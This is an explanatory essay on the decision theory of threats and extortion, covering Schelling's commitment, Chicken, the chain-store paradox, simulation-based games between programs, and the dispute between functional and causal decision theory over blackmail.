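# Giving in to threats: when it invites more of them, and whether a decision theory can be faulted for it

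## What counts as a threat, and what is a commitment policy?

A threat is an announced conditional harm that the threatener would have no reason to inflict except to change the target's behaviour. Kidnappers, blackmailers, trade unions and nuclear powers all make threats, and their targets face much the same choice. Giving in is usually less bad than suffering the harm, but a target that others expect to give in may be worth threatening again. Game theorists took up the problem in the 1950s with the Cold War and wage disputes in mind. Decision theorists, who study what makes a choice rational, came to it later. They ask what a rational agent would do when threatened, and some of them fault a theory of rationality if agents who follow it attract threats that other agents escape.

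### What the threatener would do otherwise

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) distinguished threats from warnings. For him, a threat is a declaration that one will respond to the other party's misbehavior by doing something one would plainly rather not do when the time came. In his example, a landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is only passing on information, because he would want to call them anyway. Schelling proposed calling this a "warning". If the landowner says he will shoot, he is making a threat, because once the trespasser has ignored him, shooting would get him nothing he wanted and cause him a good deal of trouble.

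Whether a demand is a threat therefore depends on what the other party would do if it had no hope of influencing the target. A lender who writes "pay the mortgage or we repossess the house" is not making a threat, because it would repossess anyway, since the house is worth money and the unpaid loan is not. The example comes from the discussion of Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of the recent debate. A reader pointed out that someone who ignored threats as a rule would fare badly if they treated the bank's letter as one. Samin agreed, and treated rent the same way, because the landlord evicts in order to let the flat to someone who pays. But he added that if the landlord had deliberately made himself into a person who likes evicting, so that tenants would fear him, the notice would be a threat.

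Natural hazards are not threats under this definition either. A boulder rolling down a hillside would roll whatever the driver below had decided, so the driver swerves and loses nothing by being known to swerve for boulders. Yudkowsky (2016) makes this point in *Ultimatum Game*, a reference page on the same forum, which he founded. In his example, a farmer would be silly to refuse a field's poor crop as an unfair offer. Samin would likewise swerve for a natural boulder, but not for one that somebody had pushed to make him swerve.

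Some cases combine a sale and a threat. Suppose a man would gain $10 from felling a tree that is worth $1,000 to the family next door, and he asks them for $900 to leave it standing. This is unpleasant, but he is selling something, because he would fell the tree if no one paid him. Now suppose the family offers $50 and he says he will fell it unless he gets the full $900. Felling it would leave him $40 worse off than accepting the offer. He would do it only to pressure them into paying more, so he is now making a threat.

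Whether something counts as a threat does not depend on how much the harm would hurt each side. Schelling disagreed with the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who had held that a plausible threat must hurt the target more than the threatener. A driver can threaten to smash an old car with a new one, and the threat may well work if the owner of the old car believes it.

Deterrence is harder to place. Imagine a government that promises war if its neighbour seizes a disputed island, and a gangster who promises to burn down a shop, at ruinous cost to himself, unless the owner pays. Give both the same payoffs: complying costs the target 5 and gains the other side 5, and refusing brings on a harm that costs each side 100. Nothing in these numbers separates the deterrent from the extortion. The difference lies in the starting point. The shopkeeper was leaving the gangster alone and would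 have been better off had he never existed, whereas the neighbour has only to stay off the island to be as well off as before. (The neighbour may reply that the island was always its own, in which case each side will call the other the extortionist.)

Under the definition, a deterrent is a threat that demands only that the target refrain from something. Samin accepted this for criminal law. He argued that locking up burglars so that they cannot burgle makes sense on any view, but that punishment that exists only to scare people off is a threat, and he expected it to fail against smarter agents. A reader objected that the state still has an interest in punishing, as an example to others. The disagreement matters because an agent that ignored every kidnapper on principle would, for the same reason, ignore a court whose sentences served only to deter.

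### Chicken and the ultimatum game

Much of the argument about threats uses two small games. In Chicken, two drivers, A and B, speed towards each other, and each must swerve or go straight. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| **A goes straight** | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

Swerving is best against a driver who is certain to go straight, since losing 1 is better than losing 100. Going straight is best against one who is certain to swerve. If A puts the chance that B will swerve at *p*, A expects 5*p* − 100(1 − *p*) from going straight and −(1 − *p*) from swerving, so going straight is better only when *p* exceeds 99/104, or about 95%. Each driver therefore has a strong reason to become that sure that the other will swerve, and to keep the other from becoming that sure about him. If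 they could agree to toss a coin for who swerves, each would expect (5 − 1)/2 = 2, which Samin takes as the fair value of the game.

Forum writers call giving in "swerving". A driver in Chicken who vows to go straight no matter what has not, strictly speaking, made a conditional threat. Schelling distinguishes a commitment, which fixes what one will do, from a threat, which fixes how one will respond to what the other does. But the vow works like a threat, because the driver would lose 100 in a crash and risks it only to make the other swerve. Unlike a driver in Chicken, an extortionist could have left the other party alone.

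In the ultimatum game, an experimenter puts up $10. One player, the Proposer, offers a split, and the other, the Responder, accepts or refuses it. If she refuses, both get nothing. They play only once. The game is a simplified form of haggling in which neither side has anyone else to deal with. Yudkowsky compares it to the sale of the only used car in town to the only buyer in town. The car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, so they have a $3,000 surplus to divide or lose. A buyer who refuses to pay more than $5,300 is in effect offering the seller $1 out of $10.

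A Responder who says she will refuse any offer under $5 is making a threat of her own, since refusing $1 leaves her a dollar worse off than accepting it. It is hard to say which player is extorting the other without a prior view of what split would be fair.

People do refuse low offers. In the experimental figures Yudkowsky reports, Responders accepted $5 in 96% of cases, $4 in 79%, $3 in 45%, $2 in 27% and $1 in 20%. A Proposer facing those people would earn $4.80 on average by offering an even split and $1.80 by offering a dollar. Yudkowsky also cites work by the economists Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, which found that Responders become far more willing to accept $2 when the rules forbid the Proposer to offer more. They seem to treat a low offer the Proposer could not avoid much as a driver treats the boulder.

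### Commitment

The threatener's problem is that he would rather not carry out the threat, and the target can see this. Schelling's solution was commitment, which means arranging matters beforehand so that the threatener will have no choice but to carry out the threat, or will have a new reason to do so. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled coming up with the idea in graduate school and quoted his early statement of it: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

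A threatener can commit to a threat by staking a reputation on it, signing a contract with a third party, or handing the business to an agent whose salary depends on carrying it out. A threatener can also make it impossible to back down. In the version of Chicken in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the other driver sees this and has to yield. In the more familiar version, he throws the steering wheel out of the window, which the New Statesman gives as an example of how it could be rational to appear irrational. The legal doctrine of the "last clear chance" assigns responsibility for a collision to whoever could still have prevented it when the other party could not. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a later book on military strategy, that the side that leaves this last chance to its opponent often has the advantage in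 a contest of threats.

A commitment can deter an opponent only if the opponent knows about it. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws out the steering wheel unseen only makes a crash more likely. Schelling borrows an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a bomb-maker walks past the London police with explosives in his coat and his hand on the detonator. He tells a companion that the explosives protect him only because the police believe he would use them. It must also be clear which actions would trigger the threat. *Credible Commitments* describes how the Soviet Union might have taken West Berlin by "salami tactics", in small steps that each had an innocent explanation, so that it was never clear when the West should carry out its threat.

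Targets can commit themselves too. A target who has visibly bound herself to refuse, or whom nobody can reach with a demand, may never receive one. Schelling suggested a law, which he admitted was perhaps impractical, that would immediately confine a kidnap victim's friends and relatives so that the kidnappers would have nobody to collect from. The target has to commit before the threatener does, because once he has bound himself, her commitment to refuse can only bring on the harm.

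A commitment policy is a rule, fixed in advance and credible to others, for how an agent responds to threats or demands. Examples are "never pay kidnappers", "pay up to $10,000" and "toss a coin". The simplest way to describe such a policy is by its giving-in rate, *q*, the probability that the target yields to a given threat. A rule doesn't count as a commitment policy if the agent keeps it secret, or if everybody expects the agent to drop it under pressure, even if the agent is sincere. Two agents may also both try to commit first, which forum writers call a commitment race. In the game of chicken, for example, the drivers crash if both throw out their steering wheels before either sees what the other has done.

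### Before and after the threat arrives

Whether giving in is wise can depend on when the choice is judged. If a Responder has been offered $1, accepting is better by a dollar ex post, that is, in the situation she is actually in. Ex ante, before she knows what the offer will be, she can compare policies. If the Proposer can tell what she will accept, a policy of accepting anything brings her $1, while a policy of refusing anything less than $5 brings her $5. If he instead made offers at random, refusing the low ones would simply lose her money.

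The threatener faces the same conflict. Beforehand, the gangster wants to be the kind of man who burns the shops of people who refuse. Once someone has refused, he gains nothing by burning the shop. Schelling noted that both parties would then like to undo the commitment but may be unable to, partly because different ways of undoing it lead to different outcomes and they disagree about which they prefer.

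Decision theories differ over which of these judgements should guide the agent. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT), the academic standard, chooses the act that will have the best effects in its situation. It cannot prevent a threat that has already arrived, so a CDT Responder takes the dollar, and a Proposer who knows this offers a dollar. The agent also considers later effects, so if paying today will bring another demand next month, it takes that into account. It can also bind itself before any threat comes, because making a commitment is an act with effects.

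Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of newer theories that includes functional decision theory (FDT). An LDT agent asks what follows if its decision procedure gives a certain answer, both here and wherever anyone else runs or predicts that procedure. A threatener who works out in advance what the target will do is predicting that procedure, so whether the threat is made depends on the target's answer, as does what happens next. Yudkowsky gives an extreme illustration in which a CDT Proposer and an LDT Responder each know exactly how the other reasons. The Proposer checks every possible offer, finds that the Responder would refuse anything under $9, and gives up $9. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that nobody had derived a formal solution for two LDT agents facing each other.

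That illustration relies on a further property, updatelessness. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned of any threat, even after it learns of one. An agent without this property could reason that refusing a $1 offer can no longer improve it, since the offer has already been made. An updateless agent sticks to its earlier judgement without needing a way to bind itself, such as throwing away the steering wheel. The difference is clearest when a blackmailer predicts the reply before deciding whether to write.

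### What giving in costs

A target who gives in can lose in two ways. First, she loses what she gives up, such as the ransom, or the 1 that a swerving driver loses. She usually knows the size of this loss when she decides, and she has no reason to give up more than she would lose from the threatened harm. Second, giving in may invite further threats. This loss is much harder to estimate, because it depends on who learns that she gave in, what they conclude from it, and whether they would have made their threats anyway. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, which analyzes what makes extortion more or less damaging, rates the encouragement to other extortionists as the strongest effect on the target's side, and suggests it as a possible explanation for the common intuition that one should not give in. Ordinary bargaining doesn't carry this risk, because a buyer who pays a reasonable price gives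 nobody a motive to harm her.

Giving in to a threat sometimes seems not to invite more of them. Suppose a woman pays a dying blackmailer who has told no one, and no one ever finds out. Under CDT, she looks only at what follows from the payment, which is the loss of the money. An updateless agent would also consider why the blackmailer wrote to her. If he wrote only because he could tell that she would pay, then her policy of paying has already harmed her by prompting the threat.

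## When does giving in attract more threats?

Before making a threat, a blackmailer has to judge how likely the target is to give in. Suppose that he gains *G* if she does. If she refuses, he carries out the threat, which costs him *c*. If he makes no threat he gets *B*, the value of whatever else he would have done. When she gives in with probability *q*, he expects *qG* − (1 − *q*)*c* from threatening her. The threat pays only if

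*qG* − (1 − *q*)*c* > *B*,

so the highest giving-in rate that does not invite threats is

*q*\* = (*B* + *c*) / (*G* + *c*).

An extortionist demands 10 from a shopkeeper. He would lose 2 by burning down her shop, and his best alternative to threatening her is worth 0. Then *G* = 10, *c* = 2 and *B* = 0, so *q*\* = 2/12 = 1/6. The shopkeeper loses 10 if she pays and 50 if he burns the shop. If she would pay one time in five, he expects to gain 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.4 and threatens her, but at one time in ten he expects to lose 0.8 and leaves her alone.

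The formula does not include the shopkeeper's own losses. If the shop were worth 500 instead of 50, she would probably be more likely to pay, but the rate of payment at which threatening her becomes profitable would still be 1/6. That rate is low because one payment covers what five fires cost the extortionist.

### What moves the threshold

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, a companion piece to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, uses a similar model. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has but costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. The ratio of her possible gain to her possible loss is therefore 2. When *B* is zero, *q*\* is 1 divided by 1 plus this ratio, or one third here. The post's rule of thumb is that extortion works well only if the ratio is above 1. By the formula, a ratio above 1 puts *q*\* below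 one half, so the threatener can profit even from a target who refuses more than half the time.

Both posts vary the example, and the threshold varies a great deal with it.

| Case | Alice's gain | Alice's cost | *q*\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original demand | $1,000 | $500 | 33% |
| She demands only $10 | $10 | $500 | 98% |
| She demands $9,000 | $9,000 | $500 | 5% |
| The button costs her $5,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 83% |
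| Bob has a button that would cost her another $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,500 | 71% |

Bob might well pay $10 to save $10,000, but Alice would have to be almost certain he would before risking $500 on the threat. A demand for $9,000 would be worth making even if Bob gave in only one time in ten, although he has little reason to give in. The button that lets Bob retaliate protects him only if Alice believes he would press it, which she may doubt because pressing it would cost him another $1,000. If Bob's wealth consisted of a PhD, which he can't hand over, Alice would have nothing to gain by threatening to annul it.

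The extortionist's alternatives matter too. If the extortionist could earn 4 by supplying the shop instead of threatening it, *q*\* would rise from 1/6 to 1/2. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests being generally cooperative as a defence, because a threat then puts future trade at risk.

So far we have assumed that the extortionist always burns the shop when the owner refuses. If he would do so only with probability *x*, his expected cost falls from *c* to *xc*, and the threshold falls too. A man who is only bluffing loses nothing by asking, so when *B* is zero, any chance of payment makes the threat worthwhile. A shopkeeper who wants to discourage bluffers therefore has to be firmer than one who faces only people who would carry out their threats.

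Threateners also differ in how much they would lose by carrying out a threat. Suppose each would gain 10 if the target gave in. For one who would lose 0.5 by carrying out the threat, it is worth making if the target gives in about 5% of the time. For one who would lose 10, the target has to give in about half the time. So when threateners vary in this way, a target who becomes more willing to give in gradually attracts more threats.

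### When giving in attracts nothing

Giving in, even at a rate far above *q*\*, brings more threats on a target only if the threateners respond to incentives, they can observe or predict what she will do, and enough threats are at stake for the difference to matter.

If a threatener would have made the threat whatever the shopkeeper's policy was, her policy has no more influence on him than on a boulder, and refusing him only brings on the harm. Some rational threateners come close to this. *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that carrying out a threat may earn a member of the mafia respect or a school bully status. Suppose that burning the shop costs the extortionist 2 but improves his standing with other shopkeepers, a gain worth 3. Then *c* is −1 and the threshold is below zero, so he threatens the shopkeeper even if he knows she will never pay.

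If threateners can't tell one target from another, whether they threaten her depends on how often people like her give in. Suppose an extortionist knows that 20 of the 100 shopkeepers in a town would pay, but not which ones. He expects to gain 0.4 from each threat, so he threatens them all. If one of the 20 resolves to refuse, he still expects to gain 0.28 per shop, so he threatens her anyway and she loses 50 instead of 10. If four of them resolve to refuse, he expects to lose 0.08 per shop, so he threatens nobody. Each payer helps to attract threats, but nearly all of those threats fall on other people. Resistance to extortion is then a public good, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out, and each target would prefer that others provide it.

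A shopkeeper's announcement that she never pays does little to distinguish her from one who always pays, because both have the same reason to make it. The announcement is more convincing if she would lose something by breaking it. The United States, for example, would lose credibility if it paid terrorists after publicly declaring that it never does.

Whether paying is cheaper also depends on the number of threats. If the shopkeeper could end them by refusing once, she would lose 50 by refusing and 10 each time she paid, so paying is cheaper if she would otherwise face fewer than five threats in all. If each payment brings another threat with probability *d*, a shopkeeper who always pays expects to lose 10/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 50 only when *d* is above 80%.

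The same figure applies if she compares policies before any threat arrives, even if she will face at most one. Her expected loss is 10 times the chance that somebody threatens a payer if her policy is to pay, and 50 times the chance that somebody threatens a refuser if her policy is to refuse. Refusing is better only if it prevents more than four-fifths of the threats. In this case, the further encounters that justify refusing are the counterfactual threats she would have received if she were the kind of person who pays.

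Suppose a blackmailer picks a woman's name from the phone book, knowing nothing else about her. He demands 10 in secret, threatens a harm worth 50, and dies the next day. If she pays, nobody learns of it, and he did not choose her because she would pay, so giving in attracts no threats and costs her only the 10. The dying blackmailer in the earlier example, by contrast, wrote only because he could tell that his target would pay. Even the man with the phone book presumably had some idea of how often people pay blackmailers, so other people's habits may have encouraged him to write.

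### Reputation and the chain-store paradox

Threateners commonly predict what a target will do from what she did last time. So it seems that a target who expects many threats should refuse the early ones and put up with the damage. Game theorists found this surprisingly hard to show.

Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, imagined a chain with branches in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If he stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town and he earns 1 elsewhere. If he enters, the chain can share the market, in which case both earn 2, or start a price war, in which case both earn 0. Every competitor knows what happened in the earlier towns. The chain is much like a target, and sharing the market is its way of giving in. In the formula, *G* = 2, *c* = 0 and *B* = 1, so a competitor should enter if he thinks the chain will share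 the market more than half the time.

A chain that shares every market earns 40 in all. If price wars in the first three towns frightened off the other 17 competitors, it would earn 85. It would still earn more than 40 if it took 11 price wars to frighten off the last nine.

But in the last town, the chain has no more competitors to deter, so it will share the market there, whatever it did before. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, works backwards from this point. Everybody knows how the chain will treat the last competitor, so a price war in the 19th town can't influence him, and the chain has no reason to start one. The same reasoning applies to the 18th town, and so on back to the first, so all 20 competitors enter and the chain shares every market. The chapter notes that the game has another equilibrium, in which the chain would always fight and nobody enters. Neither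 side could gain by changing only its own plan, but this equilibrium depends on price wars that the chain would not want to start if somebody did enter.

Selten called this a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning", and thought a theory of limited rationality was needed to explain how people behave. The argument depends on strong assumptions. The players must know which encounter is the last, and each must be sure of the others' payoffs and reasoning. If the chain never knew whether another competitor was coming, the argument could not start.

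The same backward induction applies to an extortionist. Once the last shopkeeper has refused to pay, he would lose 2 and gain nothing by burning her shop, so he won't do it. She knows this and refuses. Burning the shop before hers would not have frightened her, so he has no reason to do that either, and by the same steps nobody ever pays. The reasoning that makes the chain store give in every time therefore leaves the extortionist with no credible threat. For his threats to be credible, his targets must expect him to act against his immediate interest, so he needs a reputation or a commitment as much as they do.

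Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, responded to the paradox by arguing that players should put a subjective probability on every later move, instead of treating those moves as certain, and then work backwards, as a single person does when deciding under uncertainty. A small effect on each competitor can then justify a fight. A price war in the first town costs the chain 2, compared with sharing. If it made each of the other 19 competitors just four percentage points less likely to enter, the chain would gain an expected 19 × 0.04 × 3 = 2.28.

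That doesn't explain why a price war would deter anyone. Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) offered a reason by making competitors slightly unsure of the chain's payoffs. A few chains might be "tough", meaning that they prefer a price war to sharing the market. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published a similar model the same year.

Suppose, using Selten's numbers, that two towns are left and competitors think there is a 30% chance that the chain is tough. The last competitor will enter if he puts this chance below a half. If an ordinary chain shares the market in the 19th town, it reveals that it is ordinary, and he enters. If it starts a price war there, it loses 2, but it gains 3 if he then stays out. It can't fight every time, because he would then learn nothing from a price war and would still enter. In equilibrium an ordinary chain fights three times in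 seven, so a competitor who sees a price war puts the chance that the chain is tough at exactly a half. The 19th competitor faces a 60% chance of a price war, counting both kinds of chain, and he stays out.

Competitors need less suspicion that the chain is tough to stay out when it has more towns left to defend. The chance that it is tough has to exceed a half to keep a competitor out of the last town, a quarter for the town before that, an eighth for the one before that, and only about one in a million for the first of 20. If competitors put the chance at 10%, they stay out of the first 17 towns, and the chain has trouble only in the last three.

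Very few chains need to be tough for this to work, because the ordinary ones copy them. *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information* (1993), a set of lecture slides, makes the same observation about a related model by Kreps, Wilson, Milgrom and Roberts. In that model, a few players can only play tit-for-tat, which means doing whatever the other player did last, and many others pretend to be like them.

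In these models, a chain that shares the market even once shows that it isn't tough, and every later competitor enters. It loses its whole reputation the first time it gives in, so giving in again attracts nobody who would not have come anyway. A target who is known to have paid several times therefore can't justify refusing the next demand as a way to protect her reputation, because she has none left and, in the models, can't build a new one.

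The chain is also in a better position than the shopkeeper. A price war costs it 2, but keeping out one competitor more than makes up for that. Refusing costs the shopkeeper 40 more than paying, and each threat she prevents saves her 10. With fewer than four threats still to come, refusing would lose her more than it saved, even if it prevented all of them. Threateners who know they are among her last will therefore expect her to pay unless they think she is very likely to be tough.

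### Prediction and simulation

A threatener who can predict what a target will do doesn't need to know how she responded to past threats. People predict each other imperfectly, by judging character, but computer programs could in principle do it exactly, by reading each other's code or running copies of each other.

In practice a program has to be readable. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that agents can't interpret each other's policies when these are stored as numbers in a neural network. They had agents express their policies as source code instead, so that a language model could read an opponent's code and write a reply to it. This worked in several simple coordination games and in a foraging task that rewards cooperation. A threatener could use the same access to find out which agents give in.

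It is unclear which side gains from better prediction. If each side can predict the other perfectly, *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds two equally plausible outcomes. In one, the threatener foresees that the target will refuse and never makes the threat. In the other, the threatener commits to carrying out the threat, and the target foresees this and gives in. If only one side can predict, the post reports an argument that the other side has the advantage, because it can make commitments that the predictor is sure to see.

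In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) model games in which one player can pay a fee to learn exactly what the other will do, and then makes the best reply. They consider games such as Chicken, which has one equilibrium that favours each driver and another in which both randomise. If the fee is so low that one driver always simulates the other, the only equilibrium left is the one in which the simulator swerves and the simulated driver goes straight. Similarly, an extortionist who always checks what a shopkeeper will do ends up leaving alone one who won't give in, so he might do better not to check. Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which being able to simulate harms the player who has that ability, even when there is no fee and he doesn't have to use it.

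What the threatener can learn also matters. The threshold *q*\* applies to one who knows the odds that a target will pay but not what she will do this time. Suppose the extortionist can pay 0.5 to find out the shopkeeper's answer in advance. He then threatens her only when she is going to pay, so he never has to burn the shop, and his expected gain is 10*q* − 0.5, which is positive whenever *q* is above 5%. A shopkeeper who pays one time in ten was safe from an extortionist who knew only the odds, but this one will exploit her. If the information were free, any chance of her paying would be enough to make threatening her worthwhile.

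In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues studied a simulator who can learn only the odds of each action. Their main example concerns trust. Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot will either split a $40,000 profit with her or steal the loan. If she inspects the robot, she will still lend when it is honest 99% of the time, so Bob can make it slightly dishonest. He can keep lowering its honesty until it is honest only 100/120, or about 83%, of the time. At that point Alice gains nothing on average by lending, and can't recover what she spent on the inspection. She therefore stops inspecting, and then has no reason to lend. The 83% comes from the same sort of calculation as *q*\*. Someone whose odds are visible can move them right up to the point at which the other side would change its mind, so a target could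 give in occasionally without attracting threats.

Simulation can also make new threats possible. This could not happen in the 2023 model, because the simulator always made his best reply and so never carried out a threat at his own expense. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, dropped this restriction and let both players watch the simulation. In their setup, two programs are about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Before they move, they watch a simulation of themselves playing the same game. The simulated programs have first watched a simulation of their own, and so on. At every level there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device runs no further simulation, which ends the chain. Only the moves at the top level have real consequences,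 but no program can tell whether it is at the top.

A program that defects is therefore probably in a simulation, where defecting gains it nothing and the programs above will see it and may retaliate. Kovarik and colleagues proved that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to repeating the game with no fixed end. So two programs that meet only once can hold each other to cooperation by defecting if they have seen the other defect at any level below. But one of them can use the same punishment for extortion. It can insist that the other cooperate while it defects whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by ten, and defect every time if the other refuses. Suppose that mutual cooperation gives each program 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while its victim gets 0. A victim that accepts these terms averages about 2.7, more than the 1 it would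 get from permanent defection. In an ordinary one-off game, the extortionist could not enforce this demand because it would have no later round in which to punish a refusal.

In this example, the victim still does better than it would have without the device, because both programs would then have defected. In other games, simulation can also support outcomes worse than any equilibrium of the original game. Kovarik and colleagues doubt that this would happen often, since both sides would have to hand their decisions to programs that the device can run, and neither would agree to this if it expected to end up worse off. This argument applies less well to an agent whose opponents already have its code.

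The programs must also be unable to distinguish a simulation from the real situation, which is easy to arrange only in simple settings. In one example from the paper, Alice and Bob each give a trusted third party a program that decides how much to donate to a charity. The programs' only input is a list of numbers, which the third party can easily reproduce in a simulation. If the programs had to make the donations through Alice's and Bob's online bank accounts, the third party would first have to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems.

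## Should an agent that has already been threatened pay?

Suppose someone has been threatened, nobody will learn how she responds, and nobody will threaten her again. Refusing then seems to bring her only the threatened harm. A CDT agent pays whenever meeting the demand is less bad for her than the harm. An FDT agent sometimes refuses if the threatener picked her by predicting her response. Critics of FDT find that refusal insane, while its defenders think paying is irrational.

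### Mechanical blackmail

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates the disagreement with a case it calls mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both himself and his target. He has written a program that will publish it unless she pays $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and he can't stop the program once it is running. The program notifies her by letter. The blackmailer predicts her behaviour perfectly, and he runs the program only if he foresees that she will pay.

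He has good reason to be careful. By the formula for *q*\*, someone who stands to gain $1,000 and lose $1,000,000 should make the threat only if he is more than 99.9% sure that the target will pay. And since the program runs by itself, she can't hope that he will relent.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare two targets, Carl, who follows CDT, and Fiona, who follows FDT. When Carl gets the letter, he reasons that the program is already running and that he can't change that now. He will lose $1,000 if he pays and $1,000,000 if he doesn't, so he pays. The blackmailer can work out in advance that Carl will pay, so he runs the program.

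Fiona chooses as if setting the output of her decision function, the paper's term for a decision procedure. The blackmailer had to work out that output to predict her choice. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly and one shows 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, so will the other. So when Fiona imagines changing her answer, she imagines the blackmailer's prediction changing with it. She refuses to pay because of what follows from each answer. If her function returns "pay", he foresees it, and she gets the letter and loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", he foresees that too and never runs the program, so she loses nothing.

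A blackmailer who predicts perfectly never sends Fiona the letter, so she never has to refuse to pay. Her position is harder if the blackmailer can make mistakes. Suppose there is a 0.09% chance that he wrongly expects a refuser to pay.

| Policy | Chance of getting the letter | Loss if it comes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Refuse | 0.09% | $1,000,000 | $900 |

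Fiona still refuses after she gets the letter, even though she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake that will now cost her $1,000,000. Out of 10,000 people like her, about nine will get the letter and lose $9 million between them, while 10,000 people like Carl will lose $10 million.

If the blackmailer made this mistake 0.11% of the time, refusing would cost $1,100 on average and Fiona would pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011%, which looks like a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.) Paying and refusing cost the same at an error rate of 0.1%, the demand divided by the harm. Because the harm is a thousand times the demand, refusing is worthwhile for Fiona only if it prevents more than 99.9% of the threats, compared with more than four-fifths for the shopkeeper in the earlier example.

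### Acts and policies

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, had already described a similar case, counterfactual blackmail, in which the demand is much closer in size to the harm. An AI system has grown rich by trading stocks. A researcher who is good at predicting such systems gets hold of its source code and develops a virus that would crash the market, costing him and the system at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus will lie dormant for a day and then activate unless the system pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay.

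Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. But a CDT agent building a system to face this situation would build one that refuses. Soares and Fallenstein trace the conflict to what each is choosing. An agent that has seen the virus takes that observation as settled and picks the best act. The builder picks a policy, meaning a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation, and the best policy is to refuse if the virus appears. Soares and Fallenstein propose that an agent should choose as the builder does, which makes it updateless. They argue that such an agent loses nothing, because where it is best to take observations as settled, the best policy will take them as settled too.

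This argument compares the average results of each policy before the system knows whether it will see the virus. A system that saw the virus because the researcher had made a mistake would be $50 million better off if it paid. But the researcher could make many mistakes before refusing became the worse policy. When the virus comes, refusing costs 1.5 times as much as paying, so refusing is better on average as long as refusers see the virus less than two-thirds as often as payers do.

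### Schwarz's objection

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his criticisms on his blog. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines that you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it came out, and that a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He thinks you should obviously pay. An FDT agent refuses because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail, but Schwarz doesn't see how that bears on someone who is already facing it, for whom "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

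Schwarz later clarified that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so an FDT agent could end up in this position. He also specified that you are rationally certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't serve as a signal to future blackmailers. Schwarz admits that the case doesn't refute FDT. He says you would be insane not to pay the dollar, Yudkowsky and Soares say you would be irrational to pay it, and neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

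The example depends on a blackmailer who almost never threatens people who would refuse. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent will refuse to pay $1 only if refusers get fewer than one letter for every million that payers get. If even one blackmailer in a thousand wrote to people regardless of how they would respond, the agent would pay any demand up to $1,000. In 2022, a reader commented on the post that an FDT agent facing a fallible blackmailer will pay if the demand is small enough. Schwarz replied, correctly, that one can still imagine a blackmailer reliable enough for the agent to refuse. But refusing to pay the dollar may seem crazy partly because we picture an ordinary blackmailer, whom an FDT agent would pay too.

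Another defender of FDT, quoted in the comments, questioned whether the person holding the letter can be sure she is real. The defender argued that the blackmailer has to predict what a target would do if she got the letter, so there is a hypothetical target as well as an actual one, and a target who decides to refuse is very probably the hypothetical one. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. If the blackmailer were running a simulation so detailed that the target couldn't tell it from life, even a CDT agent would have some reason to refuse, because her refusal might be what stops him from sending the letter. But a blackmailer who judges people by their character runs no such simulation, and Yudkowsky and Soares assume only that his prediction reliably matches her choice.

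Schwarz also doubts that Fiona's calculation is well defined. If FDT in fact recommends refusing, then to consider paying she has to suppose that it recommends paying, which Yudkowsky and Soares treat as a mathematical falsehood, like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is 3,159. Mathematicians reason from false suppositions to refute them, but by their rules anything follows from a contradiction. It would be true that if FDT recommended paying, the blackmailer would send the letter, and equally true that he wouldn't. Fiona would also have to stay certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that conflicts with it, which ordinary probability theory doesn't allow. And if FDT gave a different answer to blackmail, it might give different answers to other problems too, so Fiona might choose an act here because of the benefits of another act elsewhere. Schwarz wonders why she doesn't instead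 suppose that she is the kind of agent who pays, since there could be such an agent.

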